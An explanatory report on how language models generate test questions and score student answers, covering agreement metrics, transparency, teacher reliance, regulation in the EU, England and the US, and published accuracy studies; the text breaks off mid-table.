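# Transparency of AI-driven assessment: what students and educators need to know about how LLMs generate questions and score responses

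## How language models write questions and score answers

A large language model (LLM) is a model, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to instructions. Testing companies, school authorities and teachers now use LLMs to write test questions and to score open answers, which students give in their own words. Scoring by software is the older of these two practices. An automated scoring engine is any software that assigns scores to open answers, whether or not it contains an LLM.

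Automated question writing and scoring are already routine. ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, has used AI in scoring since the early 2000s, and close to 80% of its test content now begins as an AI draft, according to Jackson's *Trust as a Product Feature* (2026). In spring 2024, Texas ran 9.7 million written answers from its reading and language arts tests through a scoring engine, which decided about 72% of the scores on its own (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, 2024).

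The students who take these tests, and the teachers who have to explain the results, often know little about how language models write questions and score answers. Which information would help them depends on how these two processes work, and one short example question can illustrate both.

### Writing the question

In one question from a public collection of American pupils' short answers, pupils must explain how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate a scoring system. The question is older than today's LLMs, but suppose a testing programme wanted a new one like it.

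Question writing starts with source material, here a short article on what the three animals eat, and a specification. The specification sets what the question should measure (say, combining facts from separate parts of a text), how long an answer should be and how many points it can earn. Someone then turns the specification into a prompt, the written instruction given to the model. Duolingo's technical manual for its English test (2025) describes engineers refining each prompt until few drafts are unusable. The model can then quickly produce hundreds or thousands of questions.

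A draft for the panda question might include a rubric, the written criteria and score levels for judging an answer. The rubric could give one point for the similarity (each animal eats almost nothing but one plant) and one for the contrast (a python eats many kinds of prey).

Automatic filters then screen the generated items. Duolingo uses language models to check for biased wording, along with a filter for words it would never accept. Other developers use a panel of LLMs as judges. The panel described in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) rejects about 36% of the generated exercises. People then review the remaining items. At Duolingo, subject experts edit each item and check its facts, and two or three other reviewers look for content that would be unfair to some test takers.

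The last step is a trial with real test takers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) states that such pilots are meant to find poor questions and measure properties such as difficulty. Texas places new questions inside live tests without counting them towards anyone's score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). A trial can catch problems that expert readers miss. For example, many pupils might write that pandas and koalas are mammals and pythons are reptiles, which is true but can be answered without reading the article. The developer would then have to reword the question or change the rubric.

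A notice that "AI helped to write this test" could describe a programme that carries out all of these steps or a teacher who generates a quiz the evening before and skims it. Students and educators learn more from knowing who reviewed the drafts, what the reviewers could reject and whether any students tried the questions first.

### Scoring the answer

A pupil might write, "Pandas and koalas both just eat one plant. Pythons aren't like that." The first sentence earns its point. In the second, the pupil doesn't explain how pythons differ, and two experienced teachers could easily disagree about whether to give the point.

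To have an LLM score this answer, someone writes another prompt. *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, by Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, describes a prototype for university essays. Its prompt contains an expert role for the model, a task description, the rubric, some example essays, passages from the course material and a template for the output. The prototype sends a separate prompt for each criterion because very long prompts make results worse. A prompt with worked examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Fu and Dhall, 2026) describes software that identifies a question's topic and supplies the model with the matching parts of the official curriculum and marking guidelines.

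The model returns text in a fixed format set by the template, for instance points for the similarity, points for the contrast and a sentence of justification. Ordinary software then picks out the numbers and adds them up, so our pupil gets 1 + 0 = 1.

The same model with the same prompt can give different output on a second run. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, use this variation in a system for primary-school mathematics. They run the marking step twice. If the two runs differ on any criterion, even when the totals match, another LLM step compares them and picks one, and a final step adds a tag of high or low confidence. They copied the design from teachers after watching five of them mark aloud and noticing that two markers can reach the same total for different reasons.

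Human review varies by system. In the Leuven prototype, a teacher must accept or edit every score. Texas sends about a quarter of answers to human scorers, whose scores replace the engine's. On the Duolingo English Test, AI scores all the answers.

### Three sources of a scoring standard

Engines differ most usefully in where their standard comes from, since that determines what anyone can disclose about them.

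An LLM given a rubric in its prompt can score answers to a question without being trained on that question, so whoever writes the prompt sets the scoring standard. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* that this makes the prompt a measuring instrument, and that if rephrasing it changes the scores, the phrasing is a source of measurement error. Hardy (2026) found in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* that even adding no more than two spaces before or after a prompt led a model to produce very different documents.

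A full disclosure for this kind of engine would include the exact prompt, the example answers, and the name and version of the model, because an update can shift scores even if the rubric stays the same. All of this is plain text and easy to publish unless the prompt is a trade secret. Uma and colleagues, for example, print redacted templates because the working prompts belong to a partner company and are typically ten times as long as the published excerpts.

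Developers in Texas instead train a model on answers that people have already scored, so the standard comes from examples. Teachers first agree on "anchor" answers that represent each score level, and human scorers train on those. The developers then fit the engine to reproduce the human scores, separately for each question. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state on testing and testified for it in court, told the Longview News-Journal that people wrongly imagine officials "casually throwing student responses into ChatGPT" (*Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*).

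The facts worth disclosing about a trained engine are whose answers it was trained on, who scored those answers, and which new answers go to a person. Texas publishes much of this. It sends human scorers a random tenth of answers, those with unusual features, and the tenth in which the engine has the least confidence. During the 2024 test period, Texas retrained the engine on that season's answers and rescored everything, so it used two successive models. These facts don't explain an individual pupil's score, because the fitted numbers inside the model are not reasons a person could read.

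Older engines weigh measured features of the text. The best-known is ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine*, whose listed features include vocabulary measures, the proportion of grammar and usage errors, and scores for organisation and development. Developers estimate a weight for each feature from essays scored by people, then apply the same formula to every new essay. ETS could in principle disclose the whole formula. It acknowledges that the engine "doesn't have the ability to read". For short answers, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) lists answer length and keyword overlap among the traditional measures. A keyword count would give our pupil no credit for the idea behind "one plant", because the answer never used the words "bamboo" or "eucalyptus".

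Real systems mix these approaches. Duolingo's writing scorer measures features such as the share of advanced words, but one feature is a coherence rating from a language model trained on expert ratings. Kim and colleagues separate the language model from the scoring formula more fully. Their LLM labels each of about fifteen ideas as fully present, partly present or absent in an answer. A simple formula then adds a fixed weight for each label and compares the sum with cut-off points. A teacher who thinks a label is wrong can change it and recalculate the score by hand.

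### Measuring agreement with human scorers

Whatever the engine, developers usually judge it by its agreement with people. The plain percentage of identical scores treats a near miss and a gross error alike, and some agreement would happen by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) gives the formula:

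$$w_{hm} = \left(\frac{h-m}{k-1}\right)^2, \qquad \text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}} = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{hm}\, n_{hm}}{\sum w_{hm}\, e_{hm}}$$

Here *h* is the human's score, *m* is the machine's, *k* is the number of score levels, and *w* is the weight that a disagreement between the two carries. For each pair of scores, *n* is the number of answers that got it and *e* is the number that chance alone would put there. Suppose a human and a machine each score twenty answers to the panda question:

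| | Machine 0 | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human 0** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **Human 1** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **Human 2** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 14 of the 20 answers, or 70%. With three score levels, a one-point disagreement has weight ¼ and a two-point disagreement has weight 1. Five answers are off by one point and one is off by two, so the observed disagreement is 5 × ¼ + 1 = 2.25. Multiplying each row total by each column total and dividing by 20 gives the count expected by chance in each cell. These counts add up to 9.4 answers one point apart and 3.9 two points apart, so the expected disagreement is 9.4 × ¼ + 3.9 = 6.25. QWK is then 1 − 2.25/6.25 = 0.64.

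The human scored one answer 2, and the machine scored it 0. If the machine had given it a 1, exact agreement would still be 70%, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) would rise to 0.75. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it can be negative.

A kappa is hard to interpret without a comparison, usually the agreement between two human scorers. Across ten short-answer questions, Kim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.88 between human scorers. The averages for automated scoring were 0.75 to 0.78 for language models trained on scored answers, 0.63 for GPT-4.1 with a few-shot prompt, and 0.56 to 0.59 for three earlier methods. Uma and colleagues, using another 2025 model and their multi-step prompts, reached 0.936 on mathematics answers worth two to four marks. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the subject and set-up as well as the type of scoring engine.

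### Kinds of transparency

People who ask for "transparency" in assessment can mean at least five things, and a student and a teacher want different answers from each.

| Kind | A student's question | A teacher's question |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of use: telling people that AI wrote the questions or scored the answers | Did a person look at my answer? | Which of these scores has nobody checked? |
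| Global explanation: how the system works in general, for every answer | What counts towards a score? | Does that match what I taught? |
| Accuracy statement: how often its scores have matched human scores | How likely is a wrong score? | Which questions should I check first? |
| Local explanation: why one answer received its score | Why did I get 1 and not 2? | Is this score right, and if not, where is the mistake? |
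| Technical documentation: the full record of design, data and tests | Has anyone independent been able to check this? | Did the developers test it on students like mine? |

Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) provides the first three on a single page. It explains that AI scores the speaking and writing tasks, that its developers trained it on thousands of human-scored answers, and that it analyses language features rather than judging as a person would. On accuracy, it reports that AI and humans agreed "about 85% of the time", roughly as often as two humans do.

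Duolingo's technical manual from the year before the guide reports the comparison with human scores as correlations, 0.84 for speaking and 0.85 for writing. If the guide's 85% figure comes from these, it presents a correlation as a rate of agreement. A correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. An engine that gave every answer exactly one point too few would correlate perfectly with the human scores but never agree with them. A teacher can't spot this problem from the guide alone, which is a good argument for publishing the documentation even though few students will open it.

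Local explanations are what students most obviously need after a bad result. In one example from Uma and colleagues, a pupil works out that two people's savings differ by 100 and gets three marks out of four. The explanation shows credit for each step of the working and a mark lost for the missing dollar sign. The pupil can act on that or dispute it. However, such an explanation may not identify what determined the score. Keulemans and colleagues concede that the justifications in their prototype do not directly reveal how the model reached its decision.

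### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the system will score accurately and fairly, and researchers measure it by asking people about it. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. To measure reliance, researchers need to know the right score for every answer and observe which scores people accept or change.

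The two can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a teacher checks all of 100 AI scores, 80 of which are right, first without explanations and then with them. Overriding a wrong score is assumed to always correct it, and overriding a right score to always make it wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong scores accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
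| All scores accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Correct final scores | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The explanation made the teacher more willing to accept the AI's scores, and a questionnaire might well show more trust too. But four more students end up with a wrong score, because the teacher now changes four fewer right scores to wrong ones but accepts eight more scores that were already wrong. Accepting wrong output in this way is called overreliance. The final 80 is also what the school would have got without any checking.

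Acceptance rates therefore cannot show whether an explanation helped. This requires measuring both the share of right scores that the teacher keeps, which rises from 90% to 95% here, and the share of wrong scores that the teacher changes, which drops from 60% to 20%.

Uma and colleagues measured how often 14 primary-school teachers accepted an AI's marks and how much they said they trusted them. When the system showed its marking step by step with a high-confidence tag, the teachers who looked at the AI's mark kept 95% of the right marks but changed only 57% of the wrong ones. With a short summary and a low-confidence tag, they changed 69% of the wrong marks but kept only 64% of the right ones. The teachers accepted AI marks more often with the step-by-step version, but reported slightly more trust in the summaries. With only 14 teachers, all from one company's staff, the study can't establish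 which format is better, but these teachers' questionnaire answers were a poor guide to what they did.

Students cannot override a score, but they can decide whether to challenge it. That decision depends on contestability, their practical ability to have a score reviewed. Under Texas's 2023 rules, a parent with concerns had to go through the school district, which could request a human rescore and paid a fee only if the score did not change. For a student, relying appropriately on the scoring engine means accepting a correct score and contesting a wrong one. A persuasive explanation of a wrong score can stop a student from requesting the review that would have corrected it.

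## What laws and testing standards require

A testing programme may have a duty to tell students about its use of AI, even if doing so lowers their trust in the scores. People can ordinarily expect to know who made a decision that matters to them and on what criteria, even when the decision is correct. This argument rests on fair procedure, so survey findings about trust can't refute it.

Students also need the information to contest a score. Suppose the pupil from the panda question loses the second point for writing "Pythons aren't like that". If a tired teacher marked the answer, the remedy is a second reader. If an engine gave no credit for that wording, it has probably treated every similar answer the same way, and the useful complaint is about the question as a whole. The pupil needs to know who or what marked the answer to choose the right complaint. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety'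 over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Sir Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. He added that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

Whoever reports a test score claims that it is good enough evidence for some use, such as awarding a university place or a licence to practise law, and should be able to support that claim. Williamson (2026) points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that agreement with human markers is not enough support by itself. She argues that testers need more evidence as the stakes rise and as AI gains more influence over the final result.

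### Reasons for keeping things back

Testing programmes have reasons to withhold some of this, most obviously test security. Publishing the prompt that scores a live question would give away the answers. But this justifies withholding the prompt only until the programme retires the question. Programmes can disclose that AI wrote or scored a question at any time without compromising security.

Coaching is a harder objection to disclosure. If pupils learn that an engine favours long answers with rare words, some will pad their answers with rare words, and Williamson lists this kind of gaming among the possible harms of AI marking. But coaching does damage only where the engine rewards something other than the skill being tested. Coaching pupils to explain how a python differs from a panda is teaching. If an engine's makers are afraid to describe it, the engine may therefore have a validity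 problem, and coaching companies can discover much of what it rewards by trial and error anyway. Because no engine measures a skill perfectly, the risk of coaching is a decent reason to withhold exact feature weights, but a poor reason to withhold the rubric.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, including prompts and training data they have spent years developing. But both EU law and the professional standards allow an independent expert or a court to examine these in confidence.

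A school can ask a teacher to explain a score, and a second marker brings different habits to the work. Running the same scoring software again will mostly repeat the same mistake. These differences are a reason to hold software to a higher standard of explanation, even though it is fair to point out that human markers rarely explain their scores either.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and Annex III lists uses that are classed as high-risk. The list includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at every level of education, explicitly including when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. It therefore covers software that scores homework and picks the next exercise, as well as software that scores a final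 exam.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. The Act's recitals give the example of software that compares a teacher's finished grades with the teacher's usual grading pattern and flags deviations. Software that proposes the grades probably would not fit that description.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it (here a school, university or exam board). Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. These cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. This amounts to a global explanation and an accuracy statement,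 but both go to the deployer, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to pass them on to students.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those who check the scores must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override its output. Article 26 requires the school to assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it. The school must also tell students that they are subject to a high-risk system, even when the system only assists with the decision, such as when a teacher approves a grade the AI proposed.

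Article 86 goes further and gives students something close to a local explanation. A person can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing a course might qualify, but a low mark on a practice quiz almost certainly would not.

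A school can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer counts as the provider if it gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. A school that officially adopted an ordinary chatbot to mark essays could have to produce the documentation that a vendor would otherwise have supplied.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the areas affected. Articles 6, 13, 14, 25 and 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national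 authorities.

The high-risk rules apply to a scoring engine marketed before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private school's engine could in principle remain exempt indefinitely. Much depends on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. It arguably should, because an update can shift scores.

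It is unclear whether students can already enforce the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing that article, and the consolidated *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the date for everything it doesn't list as an exception, so by its wording the right already applies. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk won't apply until December 2027. A school could also invoke the lenient rule for older systems.

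Some duties already apply. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level, but the Omnibus softened this to taking measures to support its development. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This would cover an AI examiner in a speaking test.

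The Act covers AI-written questions in much less detail. A tool that drafts questions doesn't evaluate anyone, so it probably falls outside the high-risk list unless it is part of a system that also scores. Article 50 requires providers of text generators to put a machine-readable mark on the output, though a printed exam paper doesn't carry that mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Deployers have to label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

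### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018 and has no grace period for automated scoring systems. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The exam questions are not, so the GDPR helps people find out about scoring but does little to help them find out who wrote the test.

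Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person must also be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

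These rules are likely to cover a fully automated language test that decides a university place, but not a weekly quiz. Cases are harder to judge when a human approves the machine's score. In their guidance on automated decisions, European data-protection authorities say that the human must have the authority and competence to change the result, so a token signature isn't enough. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit ratings, the Court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A university that applies a fixed cut-off to a testing company's scores seems to be in a similar position to the lenders the Court had in mind, though the case didn't address universities.

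In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. When she asked how the check had worked, the credit agency cited its trade secrets. The Court held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the result.

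That last idea also works for test scores. "You would have received 2 points if you had written what pythons eat" is short, and a pupil can use it. The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy with language models, because they require what researchers call a faithful explanation, one that identifies what determined the score. The fluent justification that a model writes alongside a score may not be faithful.

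The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Britain has since relaxed its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but a person who faces a significant and solely automated decision there must still receive information about it and be able to contest it before a human.

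### What the profession asks of testers

Testers also have professional rules, chiefly the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations, AERA (educational research), APA (psychology) and NCME (measurement in education). The 2014 edition predates scoring by LLM, but much of it still applies. Under Standard 4.19, programmes that score complex answers by algorithm should document what answers look like at each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. According to the commentary, they should have evidence before they use the algorithm, including its agreement with human scorers and a check that it doesn't introduce bias against subgroups. Under Standard 6.8, they should also document the algorithm's accuracy.

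Under Standard 4.7, developers should document how they write, review, try out and select questions. The standard doesn't mention AI, but a programme that uses an LLM to draft questions could hardly describe its procedure honestly without saying so. Under Standard 8.2, the most directly relevant to students, test takers should learn in advance about the scoring criteria and the intended use of the test, as far as this is compatible with valid results.

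The commentary on Standard 4.19 also offers a sensible compromise on secrecy and coaching. Developers who cannot publish their scoring rules should describe the scoring engine's general characteristics, and they may have independent experts review the details under a confidentiality agreement. This keeps the rules secret while letting someone other than the vendor look for faults, though students still have to rely on the experts' judgment.

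LLMs make the documentation harder to write. Williamson compares four types of scoring system and rates only the older, feature-based engines as fully interpretable, and only for experts. With a general-purpose language model, the tester can't fully specify the training data and has to investigate whether the marks depend on relevant features of the answer at all. She adds that common techniques for explaining such models can be misleading. Members of an NCME special interest group on AI also warn in Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues' *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) that opaque decisions risk perpetuating inequalities.

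In 2022, the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers (ITC/ATP) issued joint guidelines for technology-based assessment that cover the whole process from authoring to scoring. Like the *Standards*, they are voluntary. The *Standards* have some legal force in American schools, however, because federal law requires state tests to be consistent with nationally recognised professional and technical standards. Vendors that sell quiz generators directly to teachers face no equivalent requirement.

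### England: a human marker and "academic judgement"

Ofqual regulates school exams and vocational qualifications. In September 2023, it wrote to every awarding organisation, the bodies that run these exams, to confirm that AI may not be the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). It reasoned that marking requires human judgement, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the rule, in which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". On that wording, a review after an appeal also needs a person. Gateway, itself an awarding organisation, applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark.

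Ofqual updated this policy on 16 July 2026 but said "our regulatory approach remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf pupils. Bauckham had taken a similar position earlier that month in a speech covered by Dyson (2026) in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*. He granted that AI was already cutting costs and improving accuracy elsewhere in the exam system, but argued that as a marker it "makes mistakes, it hallucinates, and it reflects biases".

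A ban on AI as the sole marker still allows it to be used in marking in other ways. Williamson reads the rules as also excluding AI as the primary marker, but she supports trials in which it checks the quality of human marking, and she leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Ofqual's 2024 policy does not require students to be told when AI has been used in this supporting role. Its definition of AI also excludes software that follows marking tables set by experts and cannot adapt beyond them. Students in England therefore have a fairly strong assurance that a person marked their exam, but no specific right to know what software was used.

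Universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rule doesn't bind their marking. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The OIA defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student therefore can't ask the OIA to decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of 58. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI could weaken this protection for universities' marks.

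Dickinson argues that academic judgement is protected because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Whether that happened is a question of fact, and the OIA can examine facts and the fairness of a procedure. So if software proposed the mark of 58 and a lecturer merely approved it, the student can argue that there was no academic judgement to protect.

An OIA case from July 2025 suggests how such a dispute might go. An MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA considered it reasonable to give the marker's description of the marking more weight than the result from an AI-detection tool. The university won because its marker could explain the marking well, which a lecturer who had signed off a batch of machine-proposed marks would be less able to do.

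Universities usually say that a human stays involved in the marking. Dickinson argues that a mark proposed by AI quickly becomes the default, though how well human checkers catch errors is a separate empirical question. He also cites Ofqual's working paper, which says that a proper human review of every answer would bring "no efficiency gain". If so, universities save money mainly by reviewing answers less thoroughly, which weakens their claim to have exercised judgement.

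This is a commentator's argument, not a ruling, and it has limits. A lecturer who reads the essay, sees the proposed 58 and agrees has still formed an expert view, even if the number influenced it. Winning the point would not get the student a 65 either, because it would still not be the OIA's role to set the mark. The argument is strongest where the university kept no record of what the lecturer did. It gives universities a self-interested reason to document and disclose how they use AI in marking, regardless of what students think about it.

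### The United States: notice by state law

California has the most specific notice laws here, but they cover only exams for lawyers and law students. The legislature tightened control over the bar exam, the state's licensing test for lawyers, after a troubled sitting in February 2025 that included some questions written with the help of AI. Reuters' *California lawmakers impose bar exam controls after February meltdown* lists the new notice periods. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 253* (2025), requires the Committee of Bar Examiners to "provide notice" if AI is used to create questions or in grading. It sets no deadline or required content for that notice, although it requires 18 months' warning before the committee changes the vendor of its multiple-choice questions. The act does not ban AI, although GovBuddy, a bill tracker, summarises it as a ban.

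A second act, which the governor signed on 22 August 2026, fills some of the gaps. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1651* (2026), the State Bar must disclose AI-generated content on its website 60 days before the exam that uses it. The duty covers the general bar exam, a separate exam for experienced attorneys and one for first-year law students. It extends to answer keys and scoring rubrics, and study materials must carry a notice on the cover page. The duty applies even if a person has reviewed or revised the content, whereas the EU's labelling rule for published text exempts text that a person has reviewed. California's choice seems right for exams, because nearly every programme can claim some human review and notices would rarely appear if that were enough for an exemption.

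The act becomes operative on 1 January 2028. It covers only content that the State Bar develops or explicitly commissions, so it may not cover questions bought ready-made from an outside supplier. A score is also not obviously "visual or textual content", so notice of AI grading still depends on the vaguer 2025 act. The *AB 1651 Fact Sheet* (2026) overlooks the 2025 act when it describes existing law as having no specific disclosure requirement.

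Laws for schools mostly restrict AI grading and leave disclosure to local policy. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) counted 71 bills on AI in the classroom across 27 states by June 2026, of which 11 had become law. Of the enacted laws it describes, Oklahoma's comes closest to requiring disclosure. Before the 2027–28 school year, every district there must adopt an AI policy that addresses "family transparency", and AI may not be the primary basis for grading. A South Carolina bill would require schools to disclose their AI tools publicly each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0416*, in the version that passed its first chamber, would bar teachers from using AI to assign a grade for any task that requires professional judgement. Districts would have to send their schools a list of approved AI models, but the clause doesn't mention sending it to parents.

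The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Who must be told | What | Source | Law or guidance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and exam boards in the EU | The engine's purpose, accuracy and known limits | AI Act, Article 13 | Law | From 2 December 2027; later or never for some older systems |
| Students in the EU | That a high-risk AI system made or assisted a decision about them | AI Act, Article 26 | Law | As above |
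| Students in the EU, on request | The AI's role in a seriously adverse decision, and the decision's main elements | AI Act, Article 86 | Law | Since 2 August 2026 on paper; practical effect uncertain |
| Candidates who talk to an AI examiner in the EU | That it is a machine, unless obvious | AI Act, Article 50 | Law | In force |
| Students in the EU who face a significant decision by software alone | That the decision is automated, and the logic involved | GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Law | In force |
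| Students taking regulated qualifications in England | No specific AI notice in the 2024 policy; AI may not be the sole marker | Ofqual | Binding rule for awarding organisations | In force |
| California bar applicants | That AI helped to create questions or grade answers | SB 253 | Law | In force; no deadline or content set |
| Applicants for California's three State Bar exams | That the exam or study material includes AI-generated content | AB 1651 | Law | From 1 January 2028 |
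| Families in Oklahoma | Whatever the district's AI policy provides | SB 1734 | Law | Policies due before the 2027–28 school year |
| Test takers generally | Scoring criteria and intended use, in advance | AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* | Guidance | 2014 edition |
| Readers of a test's technical documentation | The basis and accuracy of the scoring algorithm, and how developers wrote and tried out the questions | AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* | Guidance, with some force through US federal law | 2014 edition |

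## Measured accuracy, bias and stability of LLM scoring

The EU's AI Act and the American testing standards both call for figures on scoring accuracy. Researchers published many such figures in 2025 and 2026, mostly for general-purpose LLMs that score from a prompt alone, as a chatbot does when a teacher pastes essays into it. The results don't apply to trained scoring engines like the one in Texas.

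### How closely LLM scores match human ones

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 22 models. It used essays that American pupils in grades 6 to 10 wrote from source texts and that human raters scored from 1 to 6. Eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each scored 1,000 essays. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) against the human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.60. On this collection, two human raters reach about 0.75, and models trained on its scored essays reach 0.78 to 0.80. Testers commonly want at least 0.70 before using a scoring engine.

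Rangel and Davalos also tested four Claude models, but on only 50 of the essays. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.75, the same as a second human. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85, so the best current models may score these essays about as well as people do, or noticeably worse.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found much weaker agreement. Six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 5,269 essays by American pupils and by university students learning English. No model's QWK exceeded 0.34, while two human raters reached 0.72 on the pupils' essays. The models ranked essays better than they scored them. On one set, Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater but a QWK of only 0.30. The paper's title is too broad, though, because all six models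 were small or already superseded when it appeared.

Results for university work are more mixed. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, collected 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the models on the other 608. The highest QWK for a single model was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.41 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. At Manchester Metropolitan, each model put only about 35% of assignments in the same degree class as the human marker.

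Manchester Metropolitan awards more of the very high and very low marks that models get wrong, but this explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest remains when Corsi and colleagues compare assignments in the same grade band. It could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, which varies in reliability. Published correlations between two markers of compulsory psychology units range from 0.47 to 0.93.

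Two more studies examine in detail whether LLMs score too high or too low. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark first-year bioscience essays. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) used five older open-weight models to score essays from three large public collections.

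| Study | Models | Answers | QWK with human scores | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rangel and Davalos | 18 open-weight models; 4 Claude models | 1,000 American school essays; 50 for Claude | 0.27–0.60; best Claude model 0.75 | Weak essays too high, strong ones too low; 12 of the 18 too low on average |
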